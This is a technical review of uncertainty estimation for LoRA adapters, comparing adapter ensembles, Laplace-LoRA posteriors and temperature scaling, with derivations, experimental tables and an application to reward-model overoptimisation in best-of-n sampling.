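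Ensembling reduced negative log-likelihood more with full training than with adapters on four of the five tasks. On HAM10000, moving from one model to an ensemble reduced it by 0.60 with full training and by 0.23 with adapters. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were 0.44 and 0.08. This is partly because fully trained members are more overconfident, and averaging helps most when some members give the right answer a tiny probability. Fully trained members can therefore disagree on labels less often than adapter members while differing more in log-probability, so which ensemble is more diverse depends on the measure.

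Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapter members differed more in weight space than fully trained members did. The strongest singular vectors of the weight matrices, which describe the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, were almost unrelated between adapter members but highly correlated between fully trained ones. Random adapters are nearly orthogonal from the start, so this result is weak evidence about whether their predictions differ.

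### Comparison with independent language models

The full ensembles in those experiments all start from one pretrained network. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a stricter reference, models trained independently from the beginning. They measure disagreement by the spread, the amount by which pooling $S$ members' predictions reduces the average loss. If $q_s$ is member $s$'s prediction and $q$ is the pooled prediction, obtained by averaging log-probabilities and renormalising, the spread is

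$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(q_s) - L(q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_s).$$

For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same one of two answers, the pooled probability for that answer is 0.79. The spread is 0.067, whichever answer is correct.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time. They stopped one model after 62.5% of its training, then trained pairs of copies from that point, giving the two copies in each pair the data in different orders. In some pairs they updated all the weights, and in others they froze the weights and trained only adapters. The table gives each pair's spread as a percentage of the spread between two independent models.

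| Model size | All weights | Adapters, rank 8 | Adapters, rank one eighth of width | Adapters, rank half of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 24.7% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 6.3 million | 28.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| 21 million | 30.7% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 50 million | 31.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| 170 million | 38.3% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% |

The adapter ensembles had 9 to 18% as much spread as ensembles of independent models. The spread grows roughly with the square of the differences between predictions, so the typical difference was about 30 to 42% as large.

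Most full reward ensembles also share their pretraining, so the all-weights column is a closer comparison for them. Adapters kept 27 to 47% of the spread in that column, which corresponds to about half to two thirds of the typical difference. The experiment does not show whether the spread shrank uniformly enough for a larger penalty coefficient to correct for it.

The adapters also predicted text less accurately. At every size and rank, two pooled adapters had a higher loss than a single model with all its weights trained further, so the adapters' smaller disagreement did not reflect smaller errors.

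Low rank may not be the only cause. The adapters started with a fresh optimiser state, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tuned their learning rate only at the smallest size. Each size and rank had only one adapter pair. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the adapters continued pretraining on general text, which differs from fine-tuning on a small set of preferences.

Shared training reduces disagreement even without adapters. If two models share a fraction $f$ of their training and then update all their weights, the lost share of the spread is approximately

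$$0.857\,f^{0.445}.$$

Separating halfway through training loses about 63%. This fits the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models with different pretraining disagree more.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost disagreement by training all the weights of two models and rewarding one for predicting differently from the other. The strongest reward increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the models' individual losses rose by nearly as much, or slightly more, and pooled predictions hardly improved. Pushing predictions apart, like pushing weights apart, can add disagreement without adding much useful information.

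These results matter for studies that assume adapter disagreement represents a model's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) uses adapters to approximate a posterior distribution over models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) takes one response from each of five rank-8 adapters and measures how much the responses vary in meaning. Each adapter always chooses the most probable next token, so the uncertainty estimate is zero if all five give the same response, even when the adapters' token probabilities differ.

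### Rank, initialisation and number of members

Higher LoRA rank does not reliably increase disagreement among ensemble members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that raising the rank increased the spread in the three larger models but reduced it in the smallest, although each member's loss improved at every model size. *POETS* found more diversity at higher rank in policy ensembles.

In the experiments of Mühlematter and colleagues, higher rank improved accuracy but worsened calibration on HAM10000, while it improved both on CIFAR-100 over the ranks they tried for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 16 rank-8 adapters reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for a single rank-128 adapter with a similar total number of parameters.

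A larger initial scale for the matrix $A$ makes the members' weights more different. Mühlematter and colleagues measured this on HAM10000 as one minus the average correlation between the members' weights:

| Initial scale | Weight diversity | Ensemble accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 85.4% | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 86.0% | 0.374 |
| 12 | 0.184 | 88.1% | 0.345 |
| 40 | 0.511 | 88.2% | 0.344 |

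Between scales of 12 and 40, weight diversity almost tripled but the predictions hardly improved. The improvement at smaller scales may not come from diversity alone, because the gradient for $B$ contains $A$ as a factor, so a larger $A$ also changes how quickly each adapter learns. Comparing single adapters at each scale would separate the two effects.

Members can also be trained on the same data in different orders, which is easy to combine with random initial weights. Wang and colleagues found that either method alone produced a useful ensemble on common-sense questions, and that data order contributed more.

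Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 20 members and found that adding members improved accuracy and calibration, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, Mühlematter and colleagues found that adding adapters improved accuracy but worsened calibration, because the ensemble was already underconfident and averaging made it more so. The best number of members for calibration may therefore differ from the number needed to estimate disagreement precisely.

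### From class probabilities to rewards

Unlike a class probability, a reward has no absolute meaning that can be checked against a labelled test set, because preference training leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined. Classification results may carry over to the predicted probability that one response beats another, but they may not carry over to the reward itself, which a policy optimises.

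Ensemble members can disagree about reward differences even when their predicted probabilities nearly match. If one member scores a response 6 points above another and a second member scores it 12 points above, both predict a win with a probability above 99.7%. A measure based on probabilities would find almost no disagreement.

Another difference is that Wang and colleagues average probabilities, while reward ensembles usually average rewards. Suppose three members' reward differences between two responses are 6, 6 and −6. Their average probability that the first response wins is 0.67, but their mean difference of 2 implies a probability of 0.88. Averaging rewards may therefore lose some of the reduction in overconfidence seen in classification. The spread used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoids this mismatch, because averaging log-probabilities for a pair gives the same prediction as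 averaging the members' reward differences. The spread is also unaffected by the arbitrary constants.

A test set is fixed before evaluation, whereas policy optimization searches for responses with high rewards. Suppose every adapter gives a greatly inflated reward to the same one response in 1,000. On a test set of 1,000 responses, this would barely affect average accuracy or calibration. But best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such response, and it selects one if the inflated reward is the highest. Reinforcement learning can make these responses common.

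Optimisation against a reward model selects responses for their high scores, including responses that all the adapters overrate. Out-of-distribution tests don't reproduce this search either. Researchers choose pictures of house numbers for these tests because they differ from the training images, not because the network makes a particular error on them.

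## How Laplace-LoRA computes a posterior over adapter weights

An adapter ensemble requires several training runs to estimate how much the weights could have varied. Laplace-LoRA estimates this from a single run by calculating how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on multiple-choice questions, where it made a fine-tuned model's confidence far more accurate. A simpler correction that applies equally to every answer achieved most of the same improvement, so the results are only weak evidence that the method identifies which predictions are likely to be wrong.

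### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Let $\theta$ contain all the adapter weights, and let $\hat\theta$ be their values after ordinary fine-tuning. The method places a Gaussian prior on $\theta$, with a mean of zero and a variance of $1/\lambda$ for every weight. The constant $\lambda$ is called the prior precision, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. For training data $D$, the log posterior is, up to a constant,

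$$\ell(\theta) = \log p(D \mid \theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

If $\hat\theta$ is a maximum, the slope there is zero, and the second-order expansion is

$$\ell(\theta) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of $-\log p(D \mid \theta)$ at $\hat\theta$. Exponentiating this expression gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$.

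For a single weight with $\lambda = 1$, a curvature of 99 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. With no curvature, the standard deviation is 1, the same as in the prior. New training examples normally add curvature and so narrow the posterior, which is how an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should behave.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, the term that would correspond to the prior, and stopped after a fixed number of steps. The $\hat\theta$ they call the MAP estimate is therefore closer to a maximum-likelihood solution than to the maximum of this log posterior.

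### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

Computing the Hessian of a large network is impractical. It can also have negative curvature in some directions, which could imply a negative variance. Laplace-LoRA replaces it with the Fisher information

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n,\theta)^\top\Big],$$

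with the gradients taken at $\hat\theta$. The average is over possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities instead of the correct labels. $F$ never has negative curvature, so the covariance

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

always exists.

Two formulas in the paper differ from these. The printed covariance has the wrong sign between its two terms, so a stronger prior would increase the variance, and a $\lambda$ larger than the curvature would make the variance negative. The printed Fisher formula uses gradients of the probability instead of its logarithm. For a two-option question with a predicted probability of 0.99, that would make the Fisher information about 100 times too small.

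*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct covariance, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the correct gradients. Yang and colleagues also add the two precisions correctly in their appendix, so these are probably typographical errors that did not affect the experiments.

The Fisher information depends on the model's confidence as well as on the amount of data. For a question with two options, let $f$ be the difference between their logits, the scores the network converts into probabilities. If the model gives one option a probability of $p$, the question adds $p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ to $F$. For the same gradient, a question with $p = 0.5$ adds about 250 times as much as one with $p = 0.999$.

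A model that has memorised its training answers therefore has little curvature and, for a given $\lambda$, a wide posterior. The wide posterior helps to correct overconfidence, but its width depends partly on how long the model was trained, not only on how much evidence the data contain.

### K-FAC for the two adapter matrices

Yang and colleagues report roughly 6 million adapter weights in their Llama2-7B experiments, so a full Fisher matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. K-FAC reduces the number of entries by ignoring correlations between weights in different layers and approximating each layer's matrix as a product of two smaller ones.

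Suppose a linear layer has input $a$, and $g$ is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is then $g a^\top$. K-FAC approximates the layer's part of the Fisher information as

$$F_\ell \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_n a_n a_n^\top\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_n \mathbb{E}\big[g_n g_n^\top\big]\Big),$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation treats the inputs and the output gradients as unrelated.

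Laplace-LoRA treats $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers. $A$ has thousands of inputs and only as many outputs as the adapter's rank, while $B$ has the reverse, so each matrix has one small factor and one large one. The table gives the sizes for a rank-8 $A$ with 4,096 inputs.

| Quantity | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| The weights of $A$ | 32,768 |
| Full covariance of those weights | 1.07 billion |
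| Small K-FAC factor, 8 × 8 | 64 |
| Large K-FAC factor, 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Compressed large factor, 4,096 × 10 | 40,960 |

Without compression, the large factor would have as many entries as a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, 512 times as many as $A$. That would cancel the memory saving that makes adapters attractive.

Treating $A$ and $B$ separately also discards the correlation between them. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each contain one weight, with $a = b = 1$, and the output is $ab$. If the data contribute a curvature of 100 to the output and $\lambda = 1$, the exact Fisher information gives the output a variance of 0.010. Without the correlation, the variance is 0.020. The data determine the product well but not how it divides between the two weights, and treating them separately counts some of the uncertainty about that division as uncertainty about the output. Tuning $\lambda$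 may compensate for part of the error.

### Compressing the large factor

The compression must not construct the large matrix even temporarily. Yang and colleagues therefore build a narrow matrix $U$, with 10 columns, such that $UU^\top$ approximates the large factor:

1. Start with zeros in $U$.
2. Take the next input vector (for $A$) or output gradient (for $B$) and add it to $U$ as an extra column.
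3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the widened matrix.
4. Keep the 10 strongest directions, scaled by their singular values, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat for all the training data.

Discarding directions at every step can lose a direction whose small contributions would have added up to a large one. Suppose $U$ keeps only one direction, the first vector is $(3, 0)$ and the next 100 are all $(0, 1)$. The algorithm discards each new vector because it is shorter than the stored one, even though the squared lengths sum to 100 in the second direction and only 9 in the first. The algorithm also allows adding several vectors at once, which makes this loss less likely.

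Write the small factor as $LL^\top$, and let $V = L \otimes U$. A standard matrix identity then gives the covariance for one adapter matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{\lambda} I - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\, V M^{-1} V^\top, \qquad M = I + \frac{1}{\lambda} V^\top V.$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that the data have removed. With an adapter rank of 8, $M$ has 80 rows and columns and is easy to invert. (The paper's appendix mentions a rank of 4, which would give 40, but the list of training settings has 8.)

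The data can reduce the variance of the 32,768 weights in $A$ along at most 80 directions. Along all the others, the posterior is as wide as the prior. The method can still be useful, because the strongest directions may account for most of the effect on familiar inputs. But the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on $\lambda$ and does not reflect any evidence in the discarded directions.

Treating fewer weights as uncertain would make most of the compression unnecessary. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) freeze both adapter matrices and learn only an $r \times r$ matrix between them. At rank 8, this matrix has 64 weights, so their full covariance has only 4,096 entries.

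### Setting the prior precision

Laplace-LoRA can choose $\lambda$ without a validation set by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Let $s_i$ be the curvature of $F$ along its $i$-th principal direction. With $\hat\theta$ fixed, the terms of the approximate log marginal likelihood that depend on $\lambda$ are

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s_i}.$$

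The first term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights, and the second penalises one much wider than the posterior. At the maximum,

$$\lambda\,\|\hat\theta\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda}.$$

Each term on the right is close to 1 if the data determine a direction well, and close to 0 if they barely constrain it. Larger trained weights therefore lead to a smaller $\lambda$ and more uncertainty. Because training had no weight decay and $A$ started with random values, the size of those values also affects $\lambda$.

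Yang and colleagues find $\lambda$ with 100 gradient steps. (In their algorithm, they call $F + \lambda I$ the covariance, but it is the precision, the inverse of the covariance.) They also tried holding out 20% of the training data and choosing the $\lambda$ that gave the best predictions of the held-out labels. This choice greatly affects the comparison between methods.

### Prediction with a linearised network

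For a new input $x$, Laplace-LoRA approximates the network's logits as a linear function of the adapter weights:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\hat\theta) + J(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the gradient of each logit. Since $\theta$ is Gaussian, the logits are too, with mean $f(x,\hat\theta)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. The method draws random logits from this distribution, converts each draw into probabilities and averages them. Computing $J(x)$ requires backpropagation for every new input, which *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a limitation.

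If one answer leads another by 4 logits, its probability is 0.98. If the lead has a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls to about 0.82. The mean lead is still 4, so with two options the preferred answer changes only through sampling noise. Laplace-LoRA therefore improves confidence estimates with little effect on accuracy.

The covariance between logits matters because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If two logits always rose or fell by the same amount, each could have a large variance, but the predicted probabilities wouldn't change. Similarly, adding the same constant to two rewards doesn't change the predicted preference between them. Yang and colleagues found that approximations that ignore the covariances between logits sometimes performed worse.

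Sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the original network can give much worse predictions than the linearised network, even though it seems more faithful. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, compared the two approaches with the same posterior. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 21.7% with sampled weights, 81.4% with the linearised network and 80.9% with the trained network alone. On pictures of clothing, sampled weights gave 84.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.41, while the linearised network gave 92.3% and 0.01.

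They trace the failure to the approximation of the Hessian. The exact Hessian has one term with first derivatives of the network and another with second derivatives. The usual approximation, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, drops the second-derivative term, which would be zero if the network were linear in its weights. The resulting Gaussian is therefore a posterior for the linearised network. The argument also applies to Laplace-LoRA, which uses the Fisher information, because the two matrices are equal for models that turn logits into probabilities with a softmax or sigmoid.

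Immer and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a two-parameter model, with a slope and a shift, that learns to separate negative from positive numbers. The true posterior allows only positive slopes, but the Gaussian is symmetric around the trained slope and also covers some negative ones, which reverse the predictions. For samples with negative slopes, the linearised model extrapolates from its behaviour near the trained slope, so it doesn't reverse the predictions.

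Adapters are especially prone to this problem because their effect is a product. In the example with $a = b = 1$, raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same small amount leaves $ab$ almost unchanged, so the full Fisher information leaves that direction unconstrained. But moving further in that direction, to $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, removes the adapter's effect, while the linearised output remains 1.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) attributes the advantage of linearisation to cases where different weights represent the same function. Sampling does less harm when the posterior is narrow. Using a narrower posterior on CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues got 80.8% accuracy with sampled weights.

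### Results on six reasoning tasks

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B with rank-8 adapters on the query, value and output layers. They used small and medium training sets from Winogrande, in which the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence. They also used ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, which contain four-option science questions, and BoolQ, which contains true-or-false questions about a passage.

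The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 10 predictions, each made with different parts of the adapter randomly switched off. The checkpoint ensemble averages predictions from the three most recent saved copies of one run, and the adapter ensemble averages predictions from three separately trained adapters. Last-layer Laplace treats only the adapter on the output layer as uncertain. The table gives results after 5,000 training steps, with $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood and ECE in percentage points. The averages cover all six tasks.

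| Method | Average accuracy | ECE, Winogrande small | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, BoolQ | Average ECE | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter (MAP) | 76.1% | 31.2 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 1.76 |
| Dropout | 76.1% | 29.4 | 29.6 | 4.1 | 18.8 | 1.58 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 76.3% | 29.7 | 27.0 | 1.2 | 16.3 | 1.28 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.2% | 24.7 | 21.9 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 1.33 |
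| Last-layer Laplace | 76.1% | 22.8 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 0.97 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 76.0% | 2.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.60 |

Laplace-LoRA had by far the lowest average ECE and negative log-likelihood. On ARC-Challenge, its negative log-likelihood was 0.88, while the single adapter's was 3.28, worse than the 1.39 from guessing.

The improvement was largest on the datasets that the model had trained on the most times. At four questions per step, 5,000 steps cover the ARC-Challenge training set about 18 times but BoolQ's only twice. On BoolQ, the single adapter was already fairly well calibrated, and the checkpoint ensemble did slightly better than Laplace-LoRA.

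The three-adapter ensemble was the most accurate method on average. Averaging the members' predictions can correct one member's mistakes, whereas Laplace-LoRA keeps the single adapter's mean prediction. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, much of the benefit of full reward ensembles came from averaging. Laplace-LoRA lacks this benefit, so it can improve the selection of responses only through its uncertainty estimate.

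With another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest or joint-lowest negative log-likelihood on all six tasks, but its calibration was less reliable. On ARC-Easy, ECE rose from 8.5 points for the single adapter to 21.6 with Laplace-LoRA. Accuracy was still 89.4%, so the method had probably made the model underconfident.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on validation data. It reduces confidence everywhere, without accounting for which parts of the input are unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace-LoRA, using a held-out 20% of the training data to choose the temperature and $\lambda$.

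They also tested the models trained on OpenBookQA with MMLU exam questions in four subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. The table averages the results over the six original tasks and over these four subjects.

| Method | ECE, six tasks | Negative log-likelihood, six tasks | ECE, four new subjects | Negative log-likelihood, four new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter (MAP) | 18.0 | 1.42 | 23.6 | 1.53 |
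| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 0.60 | 18.2 | 1.41 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4 | 0.61 | 14.1 | 1.34 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 4.8 | 0.57 | 17.2 | 1.39 |

On the original tasks, temperature scaling achieved almost 90% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in ECE, so most of the improvement can come from lowering confidence in general. In a reward model, temperature scaling would divide every reward by the same number, which would not change which response best-of-n sampling selects.

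Temperature scaling could also have improved the three-adapter ensemble, but the validation experiments do not include it. The large difference between Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble in the first comparison is therefore partly due to tuning only Laplace-LoRA's confidence. It does not show that the Gaussian describes uncertainty better than the adapters' disagreement does.

### Performance on unfamiliar subjects

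With $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood, Laplace-LoRA had an average ECE of 21.0 points on the four MMLU subjects. This was better than 35.5 for the single adapter, 31.5 for the three-adapter ensemble and 30.7 for the checkpoint ensemble.

However, the model's uncertainty did not grow enough to match its drop in accuracy. On OpenBookQA itself, it had an accuracy of 78.9% and an ECE of 6.4 points. On law, accuracy fell to 37.3% and ECE rose to 24.7 points, which suggests an average confidence of around 62%. In three of the four subjects, its negative log-likelihood was worse than that of guessing.

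The validation-tuned version did better, but only about as well as temperature scaling. Their average ECEs differ by one point, while temperature scaling varies by about five points between runs. The Laplace results have standard deviations of exactly zero on the new subjects, which suggests they come from a single run.

ECE also doesn't show whether the posterior is wider on the particular questions that the model gets wrong.

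### All layers or only the last

How useful last-layer Laplace appears also depends on the choice of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was chosen by marginal likelihood, last-layer Laplace improved calibration on the small Winogrande set and ARC-Challenge but barely changed it on BoolQ, OpenBookQA and the medium Winogrande set. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in the logits under the all-layer posterior came from the earlier layers. The last-layer version omits this variation, and its predictions are usually overconfident.

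With a validation set, the last-layer version can compensate by lowering $\lambda$ until its predictions vary enough. Tuned this way, it came close to the all-layer version on the original tasks and had a lower average ECE on the four new subjects. Yang and colleagues object that a Bayesian calculation would not assign so much uncertainty to the last layer. We can't tell from a good calibration score whether the uncertainty comes from the right weights.

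The results also do not require uncertainty in every layer. With marginal likelihood, applying the method to 8 layers gave an average ECE of 5.3 points, compared with 4.3 for 16 or 24 layers and 5.1 for all layers. The best number of layers differed between tasks.

Replacing K-FAC with a diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights, raised the ECE on BoolQ from 4.0 to 17.0 points when $\lambda$ was chosen by marginal likelihood. With $\lambda$ tuned on a validation set, the two approximations gave similar results on every task. K-FAC's more detailed covariance therefore seems most valuable when no validation data are available to set the overall amount of uncertainty.

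### A 2026 retest

Samplawski and colleagues repeated such comparisons with newer Qwen3 models and found that Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets. They singled out its high memory use as a limit on applying it to larger models. They also questioned the original tasks. A recent model answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards, so the adapter had little to learn and there was little uncertainty about what it had learned.

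Their active-learning experiment depends more directly on epistemic uncertainty. The model had to match a plotted curve to its equation. It started with 10 labelled examples and repeatedly received labels for the 10 unlabelled examples on which its posterior samples disagreed most. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA improved the negative log-likelihood, and ensembles of 10 adapters did well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature, in which case Laplace-LoRA may be least reliable where epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

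Laplace-LoRA did respond to unfamiliar inputs in another experiment, which added noise to medical images. It was more uncertain about its wrong answers than a single adapter was, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

### One mode or several

The Laplace approximation describes the posterior only around the solution that training found. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the approximation is accurate near that point but relies on a local quadratic shape. If very different weights fit the data equally well, a single Gaussian can miss them.

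Suppose the posterior for one weight has two equally likely peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Laplace's method finds one peak and gives a standard deviation of 0.3, although that of the whole posterior is about 2.0. If each training run is equally likely to reach either peak, an ensemble of three has a 75% chance of including both, and an ensemble of five has a 94% chance.

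Some ambiguities in the data don't create separate peaks in the posterior. Suppose a model scores an answer by adding one weight if it is long and another if it is polite, and all the long answers in the training data are also polite. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. For a long but rude answer, the Laplace posterior keeps half the prior variance however many long, polite answers the training data contain, so it represents the ambiguity correctly.

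Separate peaks in the posterior can give the same predictions, since reversing the signs of both $A$ and $B$ doesn't change the output. An ensemble has an advantage over Laplace-LoRA only if its members reach solutions that make different predictions and that the linearised network cannot represent.

It is unclear how often adapters do this. The low disagreement between adapters in the experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggests that they may all end up near the same peak. The three-adapter ensemble was more accurate on the reasoning tasks, so its members made somewhat different mistakes, but averaging can help even when all the members are near one peak.

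To check whether two trained adapters belong to the same mode, one could blend their updates $BA$ in different proportions and measure the training loss of each blend. Flipping the signs of both $B$ and $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so blending the products instead of the separate matrices keeps such a flip from looking like a different solution. If the loss rises sharply between the two adapters, they probably belong to separate modes, and a Gaussian around either one would not cover the other.

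## Laplace-LoRA applied to a preference reward model

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues fitted a Laplace-LoRA posterior to a small reward model. Subtracting a penalty for the model's uncertainty during best-of-n sampling reduced overoptimisation. The unpenalised reward came from the same single adapter, so the improvement cannot be due to averaging rewards across models, as it can with most ensembles. The study did not compare Laplace uncertainty with disagreement in an ensemble of full reward models, since all its ensembles consisted of LoRA adapters.

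### Curvature from preference pairs

Laplace-LoRA needs a likelihood for the training labels, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies one. A preference pair is a question with two options, and the rewards of the two responses play the part of the logits. If the reward model gives the preferred response a probability $p$ of winning, the pair adds

$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top, \qquad d = \nabla_\theta r(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_l)$$

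to the Fisher information, with the gradients taken at the trained adapter weights. The covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the sum over all pairs plus $\lambda I$, and the variance of a single response's reward is

$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla_\theta r(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\; \nabla_\theta r(x,y).$$

Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of $d$ but leaves the curvature unchanged, so the labels affect the posterior's width only through the trained weights.

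Suppose the reward is $\theta\varphi$, with a single weight $\theta$ and a single feature $\varphi$. There are 100 pairs, and in each of them one response has a feature value 1 higher than the other. With a prior precision of 1, the MAP estimate is $\theta = 1$ if the response with the higher value wins about 74 of the pairs. Each pair then adds $0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.197$ to the curvature, so the posterior variance of the weight is

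$$\frac{1}{1 + 19.7} = 0.048.$$

The standard deviation of the reward is 0.22 for a response with $\varphi = 1$ and 1.10 for one with $\varphi = 5$, because an error in the weight changes the reward five times as much at $\varphi = 5$. Uncertainty therefore grows as $\varphi$ gets farther from zero.

That growth reflects uncertainty about the slope, not about whether the reward is linear in $\varphi$. If the true reward stops rising at $\varphi = 3$, the model overrates a response with $\varphi = 5$ by 2. With 10,000 pairs, all from the region below $\varphi = 3$, the standard deviation at $\varphi = 5$ falls to 0.11, but the error is still 2.

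Yang and colleagues again trained without weight decay, so the posterior's width also depends on how long training lasts. If the response with the higher feature value won all 100 pairs, the likelihood would have no maximum and the weight would keep growing as training continued. At a weight of 5, the predicted probability of each observed win is so close to 1 that the total curvature from the data is only 0.67, and the standard deviation at $\varphi = 1$ is 0.77. A penalty coefficient chosen after a short training run may not suit a longer one.

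### Features common to both responses

If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, it contributes nothing to $d$. The data then add no curvature for its weight, so the weight keeps its prior variance of $1/\lambda$ however many pairs there are. Features that encode properties of the prompt can behave this way, because both responses answer the same prompt. The uncertainty is real, because the preference data don't determine the reward's constant for each prompt, but it doesn't affect the choice between responses.

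Yang and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it follows from their formulas and affects their two penalties differently. If we add a common feature with value $c$ to the example above, again with a prior precision of 1, the reward's variance becomes $0.048\,\varphi^2 + c^2$.

| Common feature $c$ | Standard deviation at $\varphi = 1$ | Standard deviation at $\varphi = 5$ | Difference in standard deviation | Difference in variance |
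|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 3.20 | 0.19 | 1.16 |

A variance penalty shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. A standard-deviation penalty creates score differences between the responses that are almost five times smaller at $c = 3$ than at $c = 0$, and a larger coefficient cannot correct this if $c$ varies between prompts.

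In a real network, few features are exactly equal in both responses, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. Suppose one feature has a value of about 10 and differs by only 0.1 within each pair, while a second is 1 in one response and 0 in the other. Once the data outweigh the prior, the first feature adds 10,000 times as much variance to the reward as the second does at a value of 1. Calculating the variance of the reward difference between each candidate and a reference response to the same prompt would remove most of this excess variance.

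K-FAC, which treats a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, could introduce an error in the opposite direction. In a preference pair, the gradients for the two responses have opposite signs, so they cancel for any feature the responses share. If K-FAC adds up the two responses as separate examples, this cancellation is lost. For one linear weight and 100 pairs in which both responses have a feature value of 1, it would give a curvature of 39 instead of 0.

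Under the same treatment, the estimated curvature would depend on a feature's level, even though only the difference between the two responses is evidence about its effect. If the responses in each pair had feature values of 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the exact curvature would still be 19.7, but K-FAC would give about 4,300 and make the posterior far too narrow. Yang and colleagues do not describe how they handle the two responses or give the prior precision, so it is unclear whether common features make their variances too large or too small.

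### The best-of-n experiment

The experiment follows the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward model is a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Yang and colleagues first trained both Pythia models to follow instructions, using 10,000 examples.

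The policy then generated two responses to each training prompt, and the gold model labelled one as better. Yang and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on these labels, then fitted the posterior. They mention no added label noise, so the proxy's errors come mainly from its limited data and small size. The posterior can represent only the errors due to limited data.

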